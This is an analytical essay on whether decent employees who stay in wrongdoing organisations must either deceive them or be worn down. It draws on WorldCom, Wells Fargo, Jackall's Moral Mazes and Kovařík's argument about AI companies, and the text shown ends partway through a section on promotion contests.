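# Ethical people inside unethical organisations, and what their position implies for AI developers

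## The claim and the terms it needs

Some organisations routinely do wrong, and many of their employees have moral standards no worse than anyone else's. According to an argument found in theology, sociology and business writing, such people, if they stay, either deceive the organisation in order to do right or are worn down by it. The argument is relevant to any institution that relies on the conscience of its staff as a safeguard. AI companies are a current example, though people dispute whether any of them is unethical.

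Betty Vinson was an accountant at WorldCom, a large American telephone company. In October 2000 her superiors told her to move $828 million out of a reserve account to make the quarter's costs look smaller and its profit larger. She believed that this broke accounting rules. She could do it anyway, refuse under her own name, resign, or go to the board, the outside auditors or the regulator. She could also pretend to go along and secretly work against the fraud, for instance by keeping copies for an investigator.

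According to the business magazine CFO, she told her boss that the transfer was bad accounting, made it, announced that she would resign, and then stayed. She earned more than her husband, the family depended on her health insurance, and she worried about looking for work in middle age. The securities regulator's complaint against her, SEC (2002), covers about $5 billion in false entries that she and her colleagues made over seven successive quarters.

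### The premises

Written out step by step, the two-outcome claim runs like this:

1. The organisation rewards wrong conduct or penalises people who refuse to take part in it.
2. Some members keep ordinary moral standards.
3. When these members act on their standards openly, the organisation punishes them or nothing changes.
4. These members stay.
5. Therefore they act on their standards covertly, or the organisation wears them down.

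The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. They allow for a member who objects under her own name, takes the punishment and goes on objecting, or one who moves to a department where nobody asks her to do wrong. (Premise 4 sets aside the case where she leaves.) The argument also needs the premise that hardly anyone can bear repeated punishment or futility for long without losing either her health or her standards. That may well be true, but only evidence about people can settle it.

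Premise 3 also combines punishment for objecting with the expectation of punishment, and in practice the second can exist without the first. Nobody at WorldCom seems to have punished Vinson for objecting in October 2000. The chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, heard that the accountants were unhappy and, according to a former employee, vowed that they would never be put in that position again. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, assured her that nothing she had done was illegal. The same order came the next quarter. In January 2002 WorldCom promoted her to director. Yet *Ex-WorldCom Exec Sentenced to Five Months in Prison*, in the Las Vegas Sun, reports that she testified at Ebbers's trial: "I felt like if I didn't make the entries, I wouldn't be working there." Because her expectation of punishment was enough, premise 3 can hold in an organisation with no record of retaliation, and a researcher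 who looks for it in dismissal figures will miss it.

In the two-outcome claim, "covertly" refers to principled deception, which means lying to one's own organisation, or hiding things from it, to prevent a wrong. Vinson does not fit this definition, because she deceived many investors on WorldCom's behalf. An accountant who made the false entry under a label that an auditor was sure to query would fit it. The two outcomes can also overlap, since keeping a secret from colleagues for years is itself tiring.

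### A strong reading and a weak one

On the strong reading, deception and being worn down are the *only* outcomes for an ethical person who stays. A single person who stayed, objected openly, and kept both her health and her standards would refute it. Cynthia Cooper, WorldCom's head of internal audit, is a possible example. She asked for the justification of the entries, and her team found the fraud. A defender of the strong reading can reply that Cooper's questions worked, so premise 3 was false in her case and the claim doesn't apply to her. But a defender who gives this reply every time open action succeeds makes the strong reading true by definition. The strong reading makes a substantive claim only if premise 3 describes how the organisation usually responds, and in that case Cooper counts against it unless someone shows that the experience wore her down.

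Vinson's own story does not fit the strong reading neatly either. In April 2002, after eighteen months of compliance, she and two colleagues openly refused to continue. They had worked out that the transfers would have to go on through the year, and they told the company's controller that they would make no more of them. The fraud came to light about two months later, before anyone could see how WorldCom would have treated them.

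The weak reading holds that the two outcomes are *likely*. Cooper's case doesn't refute it, and it is much closer to what most people who make the argument would defend. It is also harder to test, because estimating how likely the outcomes are requires knowing how many people were in that position and what happened to them. WorldCom's *Report of Investigation*, commissioned by the company's new board, concluded that numerous people at many levels of the company knew something of the misconduct. The public knows about the inner lives of only a handful of them, mostly those whom prosecutors charged. Nobody knows how many of the others slept badly, changed their minds about what was acceptable, or quietly moved to a job in the same company that didn't involve the misconduct.

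The cases that do become public are told by people with a stake in them. Much of what CFO printed about Vinson's reluctance came from a person close to her while she was awaiting sentence. CBS News' *2 More WorldCom Execs Plead Guilty* attributes to her lawyer the claim that she had protested and her superiors had overruled her. Her case has some independent support, because the WorldCom investigators found that employees involved in the early transfers generally understood that the transfers were improper and that some raised concerns at the time. Other famous cases have less support. Kermit Vandivier, an employee of the manufacturer Goodrich, wrote that the company had falsified test data for a dangerous aircraft brake, and his account became a standard text on whistleblowing. Fielder points out in *Give Goodrich a Break* that the only independent evidence in print for checking it is the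 transcript of a congressional hearing.

### What makes a system unethical

An unethical system is an organisation whose rules, rewards and selection reliably produce wrongdoing whatever the character of most of its members. One test is whether the wrongdoing would continue if other people of ordinary decency replaced the staff while the targets, pay and promotions stayed the same.

WorldCom in the spring of 2001 comes fairly close to a real version of this test. Sullivan wanted to move $771 million of running costs into accounts for long-term assets, which would keep them out of that quarter's expenses. According to CFO, all four people below him in the chain objected. The controller, David Myers, argued that the transfer could not be justified. Buford Yates, who headed general accounting, at first refused to carry it out. Vinson and her colleague Troy Normand took their worries to Yates.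 The entry still went into the books. Four people are not a random sample of accountants, but a fifth with an average conscience seems unlikely to have made much difference.

The definition refers to *most* members, so it deliberately covers a company whose wrongdoing could be blamed on one or two bad men at the top. The investigators did trace this company's culture to Ebbers, who reportedly called a proposed code of conduct a "colossal waste of time". They heard many accounts of him demanding results, but none of him demanding or rewarding ethical business practices. For the person at Vinson's desk, it matters which way the rules and rewards push her, not who set them. Who set them does matter for remedies, because removing two executives would end the wrongdoing in some organisations, while in others their successors would meet the same targets in the same way. Moral language about "the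 system" tends to blur this difference.

An unethical system differs from an ethical organisation with a few bad members. A clerk who embezzles from a sound company acts alone and for himself, and his colleagues stop him when they find out. Pinto, Leana and Pil's *Corrupt Organizations or Organizations of Corrupt Individuals?* sorts corruption by whether the individual or the organisation benefits, and by whether one person acts or several do. It identifies a case that is easy to overlook, the organisation of corrupt individuals, where corruption is widespread but the members profit from it personally, as in a customs office where nearly every officer takes bribes. Such an office can be an unethical system in the sense used here if its habits would draw in or punish an honest newcomer.

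The political theorist Dennis Thompson draws a related distinction in *Two Concepts of Corruption* (2013). He argues that individual corruption in advanced societies typically consists of isolated acts with limited effects, whereas institutional corruption usually lies in an organisation's routines, and respectable officials carry it out while trying to do their jobs. His formal definition is narrower than that of an unethical system. The institution must receive a benefit that helps it do its work, and must serve the benefactor in return, under conditions that tend to undermine the procedures protecting its main purposes. A legislature whose members need campaign money and give donors special access would fit this definition. WorldCom had no such benefactor, but the point about respectable officials carries over to unethical systems, as does the practical conclusion *Theories of Institutional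 Corruption* draws from it, that reformers should put less effort into removing corrupt people and more into changing the rules.

Some theory also supports treating this as a property of single organisations rather than of a country or a profession. *Organizational Cultures of Corruption* models people as feeling moral discomfort when their conduct departs from what they take to be the social norm, which they judge mostly by the colleagues they see every day. An official surrounded by bribe-takers therefore sees bribery as more normal than it is in the country at large, and feels less discomfort about joining in. In the model, two organisations in the same country can settle at very different levels of corruption and remain there. But the model comes close to ruling out premise 2 by assumption, since its agents take their standard from those around them. It therefore describes how members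 might lose their standards better than how anyone keeps them.

The remaining case is the organisation that merely makes mistakes. All companies misjudge their reserves now and then, and they may properly release part of a reserve when the bills turn out smaller than expected. Honest errors fall on both sides of the true figure, but WorldCom's adjustments all went in one direction. They were made in the weeks after a quarter had ended, and they kept reported line costs (what it paid to use other companies' networks) at about 42% of revenue when the true figure typically exceeded 50%. WorldCom also had a standing procedure for revenue, "Close the Gap", in which staff calculated the difference between projected and target revenue and kept a list of accounting "opportunities" for filling it. An organisation's response to discovery is also evidence of whether it made an honest mistake. When Myers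 learned in July 2001 that internal auditors had begun a review of line costs, he told an employee to keep them out of the part of the accounting system that showed the adjustments.

### Three meanings of "worn down"

People who make the two-outcome claim use "worn down" to mean at least three things. One is exhaustion, in which the person's health or motivation fails but her moral standards stay the same. Another is assimilation, in which she gradually adopts the organisation's standards. Sometimes the phrase also covers being driven out, in which the organisation dismisses her or makes her position unbearable.

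Vinson showed signs of both exhaustion and assimilation. She woke in the night and could not get back to sleep, lost weight, and withdrew from her colleagues for fear of letting something slip. She had also begun to reason that Sullivan was one of the most admired finance chiefs in the country, and that if he thought the transfer was all right, she was in no position to question it. The assimilation was never complete, since what she was doing still kept her awake. WorldCom dismissed her in August 2002, but it did so because prosecutors were about to charge her, so her dismissal does not count as driving out an objector.

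These meanings make different predictions. An exhausted person should report a great deal of distress, while a person who has assimilated should report less distress over time, because what she does no longer offends her. Suppose a researcher surveys the staff of a corrupt agency. Whether they are miserable, are content or have left, the agency has worn them down in one of the three senses. Only somebody who stays, objects openly and flourishes would count against the claim, and a determined defender could say that she had compromised without noticing, or that she would be worn down later. A claim that fits every result is hard to refute, and for the same reason it tells us very little about what will happen to a given person.

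Being driven out should not count, because premise 4 requires that the person stays. Anyone who makes the claim should therefore specify whether they expect exhaustion or assimilation, since evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. They should also specify the kind of job and roughly how many years it would take.

### Where the claim comes from

The two-outcome claim has no single known author, and its parts come from several writers. The best-known precursor is Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, whose *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) argued that people behave worse as members of groups than as individuals. An EBSCO reference article connects the book with what Niebuhr learned as a pastor in Detroit, which was that the city's industrialists were no less moral in their personal relations than the average labourer, but at work they operated under the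 impersonal laws of profit, supply and demand.

He also explained how decent members make the group worse. "Patriotism transmutes individual unselfishness into national egoism", he wrote, in a passage that PEN America's *The Self-Deceptions of Empire* quotes. A citizen who gives up her own interests for her country is being generous, but her generosity strengthens a body that pursues its own interests against everyone else's. Something like this happened in Sullivan's office. According to Accounting Today's *WorldCom Accountants Take Stand in Ebbers Trial*, Vinson later testified that Sullivan told the accountants to "hang in there, help him get through the quarter". He was appealing to their loyalty, and Vinson's colleagues knew her as a loyal employee.

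Niebuhr explains how premises 1 and 2 can both be true, but he does not establish the conclusion. Kuo, a blogger who has run companies, credits him with the view that a bad system will most likely change a good person who enters it. This is the weak reading with assimilation as the expected outcome, and Kuo supports it mainly with personal experience of clients and churches.

The sociology of bureaucracy comes closer to the individual member. In a 1919 lecture, the German sociologist Max Weber described the good official as someone who warns his superior against a mistaken order and then, if the superior insists, carries it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. Weber considered this the official's honour and believed that the whole administrative apparatus would collapse without it. Vinson resembled Weber's official when she gave her warning in October 2000 and then made the entry.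 In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton added that such discipline can change people until they treat following the rules as an end in itself. Later writers on corporate life, including Robert Jackall and Zvi Mowshowitz, supplied much of the material on rewards and promotion that premise 1 needs.

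## How an organisation can do wrong when its members are decent

Premise 1 of the two-outcome claim is that the organisation rewards wrong conduct or penalises refusal. WorldCom's executives wanted false entries, but managers can also make the premise true while wanting nothing worse than higher sales. How the premise comes to be true matters for the rest of the argument, because staff know that something is wrong in some cases but not in others.

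### Paying for what can be measured

Economists have worked out one mechanism, pay, in some detail. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied jobs made up of several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics of such plans feared that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography classes the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own rating.

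Suppose a bank employee has ten hours to divide between selling accounts and giving customers honest advice, which sometimes means telling them not to buy. Each hour of selling earns her a bonus of 20. An hour of advice earns her nothing, but she cares about her customers and values giving it as much as a payment of 15. Each hour she spends on advice instead of selling leaves her 5 worse off, so she sells for all ten.

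Raising her salary doesn't help. If the bank pays her an extra 1,000 whatever she does, her total is 1,200 − 5*h*, and the best choice of *h* is still zero. Lowering the bonus does help, even though she cares about her customers exactly as much as before. At a bonus of 14, her total is 140 + *h*, so she spends all ten hours on advice, as she would at any other bonus below 15.

The all-or-nothing result depends on every hour of advice being worth the same to her. More realistically, the first hour might be worth 25, the second 23, and so on down to 7 for the tenth. She then gives three hours of advice if the bonus is 20, and eight if it is 10. A larger bonus still reduces the advice she gives, but gradually.

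In Holmstrom and Milgrom's own model the push is stronger, because the worker has no preference between the tasks. She will work up to a certain amount without any incentive, and if her pay is flat she will divide that time however the employer asks. Her pay is α*x* + β, where α is the bonus rate, *x* is the measured result and β is the flat part. If α is even slightly above zero, only time on the measured task raises her pay, so she spends none on the unmeasured task. The model also makes the unmeasured task essential, so a positive α leaves the whole job worthless. A negative α makes her abandon the measured task and work less. The best contract therefore sets α to zero and pays a fixed wage, even though the employer could have rewarded the measured task.

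The same reasoning suggests that another remedy is to put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. A bank could pay its sales staff by results and have other staff on a flat salary advise the customers.

Neglecting advice is far less serious than forging a signature, but a sales quota can lead an employee to do both. Suppose the bank pays no bonus but dismisses anyone who makes less than six hours' worth of sales, and that losing the job is worth −100 to the employee. Ten hours of advice are now worth 150 − 100 = 50 to her, while six hours of selling and four of advice are worth 60, so she meets the quota. But suppose the branch has only enough willing customers for four hours of selling. She can spend all ten hours on advice, miss the quota and end up with 50. Or she can fake the remaining sales, which takes almost no time, spend six hours on advice and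 end up with 90, minus the guilt she feels about cheating. She cheats if that guilt is less than 40, and stays honest and loses her job if it is more.

### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Something close to this happened at Wells Fargo, a large American bank. Its retail arm, the Community Bank, tried to sell more products to each existing customer, and the parent company reported the number of products per household to investors as proof that the strategy worked. In the statement of facts in its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice, the bank admitted that by about 2010, people in various parts of the Community Bank thought the sales targets were far too high to meet with products that customers wanted or would use. Managers responded by pressing staff harder.

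Bankers then turned to practices that the staff called "gaming". They forged customers' signatures to open accounts, and moved customers' money into new accounts without permission so that the accounts would count as sales. Some changed the phone number or email address on the paperwork so that the customer would not find out. Others got customers' consent by talking them into accounts that they knew the customers did not need.

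The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* says that the bank had as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers never authorised, and that it paid regulators $185 million in 2016. The bank's admissions to the Department of Justice cover a longer period, from 2002 to 2016, and give the number of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products only as "millions". Between 2011 and 2016, the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation of their sales practices and dismissed over 5,300. It eventually agreed to pay $3 billion to settle the criminal investigation and two related civil cases.

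Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), from an inquiry supervised by four of the bank's independent directors, found that employees who broke the rules most often blamed sales pressure, and less often their incentive pay. That fits the quota in the example better than the bonus. Senior managers called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily and monthly reports ranked managers against one another, and in some areas supervisors phoned their subordinates several times a day to ask about sales.

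The inquiry also has some evidence that the goals themselves caused the trouble. Its consultants looked at the share of new accounts into which customers paid more than a trivial sum. This share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, and it exceeded 95% by 2016, after the goals had stopped growing so fast. The recovery is hard to interpret, because the bank was also watching its staff more closely by then. The monthly figures are more telling. Each January the bank ran a campaign with higher daily targets, and from 2008 the January share was below the monthly average every year. Largely the same people worked in the branches in December and in January, so a change in their characters can't explain the drop. (Customers may have less to deposit just after Christmas, which could account for part of it.)

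People who objected fared differently depending on their rank. By 2012 some regional executives were regularly telling Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank, that the goals were too high and led to worthless accounts and misconduct. One of her senior staff suggested ending incentive payments for accounts that never received any money. Tolstedt was unwilling to change the sales model fundamentally. Wells Fargo's directors reported that even senior leaders were often afraid to disagree with her, but they also recorded some small successes for those who objected. The bank lowered its goals for 2013, and in 2014 it dropped the ranking reports after regional leaders complained about the shaming that went with them. When the board dismissed four of the Community Bank's officers in 2017, it gave credit to other leaders who had challenged the goals in good faith. Premise 3 of the two-outcome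 claim is roughly right in its milder form for these executives, who objected openly but changed little.

Bankers and tellers complained regularly too, and their complaints reached the senior leadership. But a banker could run into trouble without complaining. If she missed her goal because she didn't cheat, her manager could criticise or dismiss her for poor sales, and her file would show no objection and no retaliation. The bank could also dismiss her if it caught her cheating. Almost all of the dismissals and resignations over sales misconduct were at branch level.

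These findings come from parties with interests of their own. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) called the analysis only nominally independent. The directors' report appeared two weeks before the shareholders' meeting, and a firm that advises shareholders had already recommended votes against all four directors who supervised it. Directors in that position could be expected to find that managers had kept information from the board, and they did. The admissions to the Department of Justice support the central finding that the goals and the pressure caused the misconduct, but they are not entirely separate evidence, because prosecutors relied partly on material from the board's own inquiry.

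### A choice that no employee would make

Wells Fargo's bankers gained something by cheating, but Vojta Kovařík asks whether a company could do something that all its employees oppose. In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (2025), he imagines an AI company with two options. Option A has a 10% chance of destroying the world and a 90% chance of doing nothing. Option B is certain to lose the company 20% of its market share. Option A has no benefits, and everyone knows these figures.

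For a company that cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, because its shares would be worthless either way. If its value is proportional to its market share, option A leaves it with 90% of that value on average, and option B leaves it with 80%. It should therefore choose A, and keep choosing it until the chance of destroying the world reaches 20%. Almost anyone would choose B, and Kovařík asks how the company could still end up with A.

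Hiring is the simplest mechanism that would work on decent people. Bribery could also work, but people who take money to gamble with the world are not obviously decent. Suppose that people's estimates of the risk in option A are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and that the average estimate, 10%, is correct. If the company hires only people who put the risk below 5%, it can still choose from a quarter of all candidates, and its staff will believe on average that the risk is 2.5%. None of them is lying or has low standards. This can happen without anyone planning it, since people who think the risk is high may never apply.

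The two-outcome claim doesn't cover staff whom a company selects in this way. They don't believe they are doing anything wrong, so they have nothing to hide from their employer and no reason to feel worn down, but the company can still do great harm.

### Divided knowledge

Decent people can also take part in something harmful because none of them knows enough to recognise it. In Kovařík's example, no employee would accept a 10% risk of extinction, but recognising the risk requires knowing three facts. The company assigns each fact to a different team, and the teams rarely talk.

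Three teams of conscientious people could all reasonably wait for more evidence that a product is dangerous, even though a single person with access to all their files would have raised the alarm. Suppose a careful employee would initially put the chance of danger at 10%, and each team then finds one clue that is three times as likely to turn up if the product is dangerous as if it is safe. One clue raises the estimate to 25%, and at that level a sensible person might wait. Someone who had all three clues would put the chance at 75%, provided the clues are independent of one another.

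Wells Fargo's directors say that the departments that should have caught the misconduct took a "transactional" approach. Human resources had a great deal of information about individual cases but no way to put it together. Lawyers dealt with one lawsuit at a time. Auditors checked whether the controls worked, largely found that they did, and did not think it was their job to ask why so many people were cheating. The directors also say that, well into 2015, staff in these departments mistakenly believed the practices did not harm customers, because they counted only financial losses such as fees and penalties as harm.

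Nobody had to plan any of that, but some of the ignorance was deliberate. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked for the total number of people whom the Community Bank had dismissed over sales practices. Managers told it about 230 dismissals and did not give the total. The board learned the true figure, about 5,300, from the settlements with regulators in September 2016. Tolstedt and her risk officer had worked to keep such numbers from the board, though the directors think that the two probably wanted to deal with the problem on their own terms rather than to encourage it. (Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice.)

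Divided knowledge can explain the conduct of an auditor or lawyer who saw a few odd cases and moved on. Such a person doesn't have to deceive the bank or give up her standards, at least until she puts the pieces together. But divided knowledge can't explain the conduct of the Community Bank's own leaders, who first learned of the problem in 2002, when the bank dismissed a group of employees in Fort Collins, Colorado, for gaming. In 2004, an internal investigations manager wrote of a "growing plague" that he wanted the head of the business to keep in mind. Nor can it explain the conduct of bankers who forged signatures, since they knew what they were doing.

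### Expecting a substitute to comply

Even an employee who knows all the facts may go along because she expects someone else to do the work if she refuses. Kovařík describes a company that dismisses or sidelines anyone who dissents and replaces them with someone who will comply. The harm still happens, and the dissenter has lost her job. He treats this as a coordination problem, in which people could get what they all want by acting together but not by acting alone.

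Suppose five engineers all think their company should not release a product. The company needs three of them to approve the release, so three refusals would stop it. Stopping it is worth 100 to each engineer, and an engineer who refuses loses 30 in pay and prospects. If she expects the other four to approve, she expects to lose 30 by refusing and achieve nothing. If she expects exactly two others to refuse, her own refusal would stop the release and leave her 70 better off. In general, she should refuse if she thinks there is more than a 30% chance that her refusal will decide the outcome.

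The same five people, with the same values, can settle into either of two patterns. In one, everybody approves because they expect everybody else to. In the other, three refuse, and none of the three has a reason to back down. The outcome depends on what they expect of each other, which an employer can influence by publicly punishing the first person to object or by discouraging talk between teams. The second pattern is much harder to reach when the company can recruit replacements, because the three must then count on people they have never met to refuse as well.

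At WorldCom, Vinson and two colleagues refused together, roughly as the coordination account would predict. But their discovery that the transfers would have to continue may have mattered more.

Refusing usually changes something even when a substitute is available. Kovařík points out that replacing someone causes delay, and that the replacement will probably be less skilled, since otherwise the company would have hired that person first. He therefore advises people not to comply with things they oppose. In the example, if a single refusal would delay the release and the engineer values the delay at 40, she should refuse even when she is certain that nobody will join her. Whether expecting a substitute also excuses someone who complies is a separate, moral question.

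Wells Fargo dismissed more than 5,300 people for sales misconduct, but the misconduct continued until the bank abolished its sales goals in 2016. This suggests that replacing staff made little difference there. The case is about as close as a real company gets to the earlier test of an unethical system, which is whether the wrongdoing survives a change of staff. But many of the original staff and managers stayed, so it is not a clean test. We also can't tell from the dismissal figures how many of the remaining bankers complied because they expected others to.

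### Whether this describes AI companies

Kovařík is careful about how much he has shown. He calls his list of mechanisms an existence proof, which means that it establishes that a company could act against the wishes of all its employees. He thinks the mechanisms play some role in real AI companies, but he doesn't know how large a role, and he allows that the overall effect of what goes on inside them could be towards responsible behaviour. (An OpenAI employee who replied to the post had heard colleagues use the argument from replaceability, but doubted that divided knowledge mattered much there.)

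Another reader offered a different explanation, which they considered at least as important as Kovařík's. Staff may support a risky decision because they believe their company's survival makes the world safer. A leading AI company can argue for good policies and take cheap safety precautions that a rival might skip. If it went bankrupt, a less responsible company might take its place. On this view, the employees do not secretly prefer option B, because they think Kovařík has left out its most important consequence, which is what the competitor does with the extra 20% of the market.

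This is a serious objection, and it changes what we need to find out. If the employees are right, the company may not be doing wrong, in which case premise 1 is false of it. If they are wrong, they resemble the people in the hiring example, who are decent and sincere but mistaken about the facts. The reader who raised the point was unsure how often this reasoning is mistaken, but worried that so many people at so many companies believe it of their own employer. If the staff of one company think they would use power better than a rival would, and the rival's staff think the reverse, at least one group is wrong. The belief is also convenient, because it lets people keep their jobs and still think well of themselves.

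Replaceability therefore arises at two levels. An engineer may think that another engineer would do her work, and her chief executive may think that another company would build the same product. If the engineers refused together, the first reason for going ahead would disappear, but the second would remain.

### Many hands

Even when people know the facts and could make a difference, each may feel that somebody else is mostly responsible for the wrong. Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in small ways to what a large organisation does that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result.

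Divided labour differs from divided knowledge because everyone involved may be fully informed. At Wells Fargo, planners set a sales target for the year. Regional managers divided it among districts, and district managers passed it on to branches and telephoned to ask how things were going. A banker, who had not chosen the target, then opened an account that the customer had not asked for. The planners never touched a customer's file. Most of the people in between could describe their part as ordinary work. Setting a sales target is ordinary work too, and the bank's directors themselves remark that there is nothing necessarily pernicious about sales goals.

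A person's responsibility for a wrong does not shrink as more people join in. If three people steal a piano together, each of them has stolen a piano. But it is comforting, and easy, to believe that one's own contribution is small.

For years, responsibility for misconduct at Wells Fargo fell on the last person in the chain, because the banker's name was the only one on the forged document. Whenever John Stumpf, the chief executive, heard reports of misconduct, he concluded that a few bad employees were causing it and that the great majority behaved properly. Wells Fargo's directors found that the bank usually dismissed the offender without asking what had led to the offence. Each dismissal gave managers the impression that they had dealt with the problem, and the sales goals stayed the same. The board held the people who had set and enforced those goals responsible only after the scandal,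 when it took back or cancelled more than $180 million of senior leaders' pay.

### Bad apples and bad barrels

Psychologists call Stumpf's explanation the "bad apples" view of misconduct. The alternative, the "bad barrel" view, is that the organisation itself draws people into misconduct. The evidence from Wells Fargo doesn't fit either view perfectly. Tens of thousands of employees faced allegations, and it is unlikely that the bank had hired that many dishonest people by accident. Yet misconduct clustered in places such as Los Angeles and Arizona, where particular managers pushed unusually hard. Those managers were individuals with their own characters, but they were also part of the organisational environment for the bankers who worked under them.

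A meta-analysis of more than thirty years of research on unethical decisions at work examined both kinds of cause and a third, the nature of the moral issue itself. The researchers concluded that such decisions have many causes at once, and they called for more studies that measure the different kinds together. Without such studies, it is hard to say how much each kind contributes.

A deeper difficulty with asking how much individuals and organisations each explain is that a survey of one organisation at a single time cannot detect the effect of an incentive all its members share. Suppose the bank in the earlier example has ten employees who differ only in how much they value an hour of honest advice. The first values it at 11, the second at 13, and so on up to 29 for the tenth. With a bonus of 20, the five who value advice at less than 20 spend all their time selling, and the other five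 advise. A researcher who surveyed this bank would find that differences in character account for all the differences in behaviour and the bonus for none, because everyone has the same bonus. But if the bank cut the bonus to 10, all ten would give honest advice. To measure the effect of the bonus, the researcher would have to compare banks that pay different bonuses, or follow one bank while its bonus changes.

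## What large hierarchies reward and whom they promote

Bonuses and promotions both affect how people behave in their current jobs, but promotions also determine who will set targets, hear complaints and choose the next people to promote. If large organisations tend to promote people who go along with wrongdoing, premise 1 of the two-outcome claim could become truer every year even if the pay scheme stays the same.

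Robert Jackall, an American sociologist, wrote the best-known account of how promotion works in big companies, *Moral Mazes* (1988). He interviewed managers at every level of a textile maker, a chemical company and a large public relations agency. He called the textile maker Weft Corporation and the chemical company Alchemy Inc., which belonged to a conglomerate he called Covenant Corporation. *Moral Mazes Redux* (Jackall, 2009) adds that he gathered material at 36 other corporations, which ultimately denied him full access, and made case studies of 18 whistleblowers in 13 organisations. He wanted to know how bureaucracy shapes people's moral sense, so most of what he describes is ordinary management rather than fraud.

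### The rules managers actually followed

When managers described their work to him, they nearly always began by naming the person they reported to. Each manager collected profit targets from his subordinates, turned them into a promise to his own boss, and so on up to the chief executive. A good subordinate kept his boss from promising too much, warned him of trouble and never contradicted him in public. In return, he could expect some protection when he made a mistake, and perhaps a better job if his boss got one. After a new chief executive took over Covenant in 1979, the new president of Alchemy put former associates into almost every important position, which Alchemy's managers thought was only natural.

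Managers in this chain took credit for their subordinates' work and left the details to them. One executive said he avoided telling people exactly what to do because, if the plan failed, he would share the blame and could no longer criticise them for it. Setting a vague objective also spared him from knowing how his subordinates had met it, which was useful if they had to do something unpleasant.

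Blame went to whoever was in charge when a problem surfaced, as happened with Covenant's gas contract. The company had agreed to supply a customer with natural gas at 20 cents a unit, and the market price then rose to $2. The chief executive wanted the loss off his capital accounts, so a subordinate sold the business to a buyer who took over the contract. In exchange, Covenant promised to buy gas from that buyer at inflated prices for its own plants. A vice-president in the chemical company later took charge of some of those plants in a reorganisation. He had played no part in the deal, but his division now lost money every month, and he eventually resigned.

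Managers could avoid this fate by moving on before the costs of their decisions came due. Both Covenant and Weft rewarded managers for a high return on assets, which a manager can raise by putting off maintenance and replacement. The managers called this "starving" a plant if it was brief and "milking" it if it went on longer. Suppose a plant has assets of $100 million and earns $15 million a year before maintenance, which costs $3 million. A manager who maintains it properly shows a return of 12%. One who skips maintenance for two years shows 15% and gets promoted. His successor has to spend $9 million in her first year, for that year's work and the two years he skipped, and shows 6%. Anyone comparing their figures will think he was a much better manager.

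That comparison would fail if somebody kept a record of who had decided what. In an interview, Laroche and Jackall (2006), the sociologist insists that big corporations had no system at all for tracking credit or blame. Managers also preferred talking to writing, and they talked in a way that left room to retreat. They understood one another's words as provisional, so that a phrase could take on a new meaning if circumstances changed. (He didn't regard most of this as an attempt to deceive, because experienced managers knew how to decode it. A manager at Weft who failed to decode it didn't realise until the next day that his boss had fired him.)

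Results were only part of what a manager needed. At Alchemy, managers placed the "breaking point" at grade 13 of 25, which marked off the top 8.5% of management. Beyond it, everyone assumed that everyone else was competent. A manager who regularly missed his profit targets would not survive, but one with the right social skills would rise even if he sometimes missed them. A manager who lacked those skills would not rise even if he always met his targets.

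### What happened to people who objected

These rules don't require anyone to do wrong, but they make it risky to point out that someone else is doing wrong, particularly one's boss. Jackall tested this by describing the case of an accountant, Brady, to managers at the companies he studied. Brady had uncovered manipulation of his company's books, pursued it, and then realised that the chief executive was behind it. The managers saw no moral question in the case. They thought Brady had broken the basic rules of office life by going around his boss and reporting something his boss did not want reported. They also said he could have left the matter alone, because plenty of executives must have known, it was somebody else's responsibility, and nothing he did would make any difference.

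They seem to have accepted that Brady was right about the accounts and still thought he had behaved badly. It would have been more reassuring if they had disputed his facts.

A middle manager at Alchemy said that speaking out had hurt him because it got him labelled a troublemaker, and the label was very hard to lose. He said his boss, who had learned to keep his mouth shut, was popular. Another manager attributed his own rise to discretion. He had saved the company a lot of money and protected several people in the process, and his superiors knew he would not talk about it. He called their trust the biggest thing he had going for him.

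Both men were describing their own careers, and people sometimes misjudge why they did or did not get a job. The outspoken man may have had other faults. But the two accounts agree with what the people in charge of promotions said. They said an executive might well respect a subordinate's refusal to work on weapons or with chemicals for nuclear power. But a subordinate who objected publicly would have no chance of a higher post, because his superiors would wonder what he might refuse next.

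This is premise 1 in a milder form than at WorldCom or Wells Fargo. The penalty for objecting is that people stop being promoted, and many could live with that. Jackall met managers who had given up on promotion and settled into comfortable positions. Their superiors left them there as long as they did the work, and even protected them somewhat during reorganisations. The ambitious managers looked down on them. One called them "drones", although he admitted that the company could not run without them.

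These managers weaken the two-outcome claim, because they suggest that a person with ordinary standards could stay in a large company for decades without deceiving anyone or wearing herself out, if she gave up influence. But this works only if her own job doesn't require her to do wrong, and Betty Vinson's did. Someone who gives up influence also leaves the decisions to the people who kept competing.

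### A contest that everyone loses

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the book as a description of something worse than office politics. His theory of the cause, outlined in *Mazes Sequence Summary*, starts from competition among too many managers for too few promotions. Past a certain level, everyone assumes that the managers are equally skilled, so doing the job better won't set anyone apart. They have to compete instead on how much of themselves they will give up.

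For example, suppose ten equally able managers compete for one promotion, which is worth 100 to each of them. If they all behave normally, each has one chance in ten and can expect to gain 10. Then one of them gives up her evenings and stops saying what she thinks, which she counts as a loss of 15. If that makes her certain to win, she comes out 85 ahead, so the others copy her. Each then has one chance in ten again but has also lost 15, and so can expect to end up 5 behind.

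In an ordinary market, people who expect a loss leave, so managers would leave until six remained and each one's share of the 100 was about 17, just enough to cover the cost. But a manager's contacts, status and knowledge of who is who are worth little at another company. If leaving means losing 20, all ten would rather stay and lose 5. Zvi calls this "super-perfect" competition, in which people who cannot easily leave compete with everything they have and still end up worse off.

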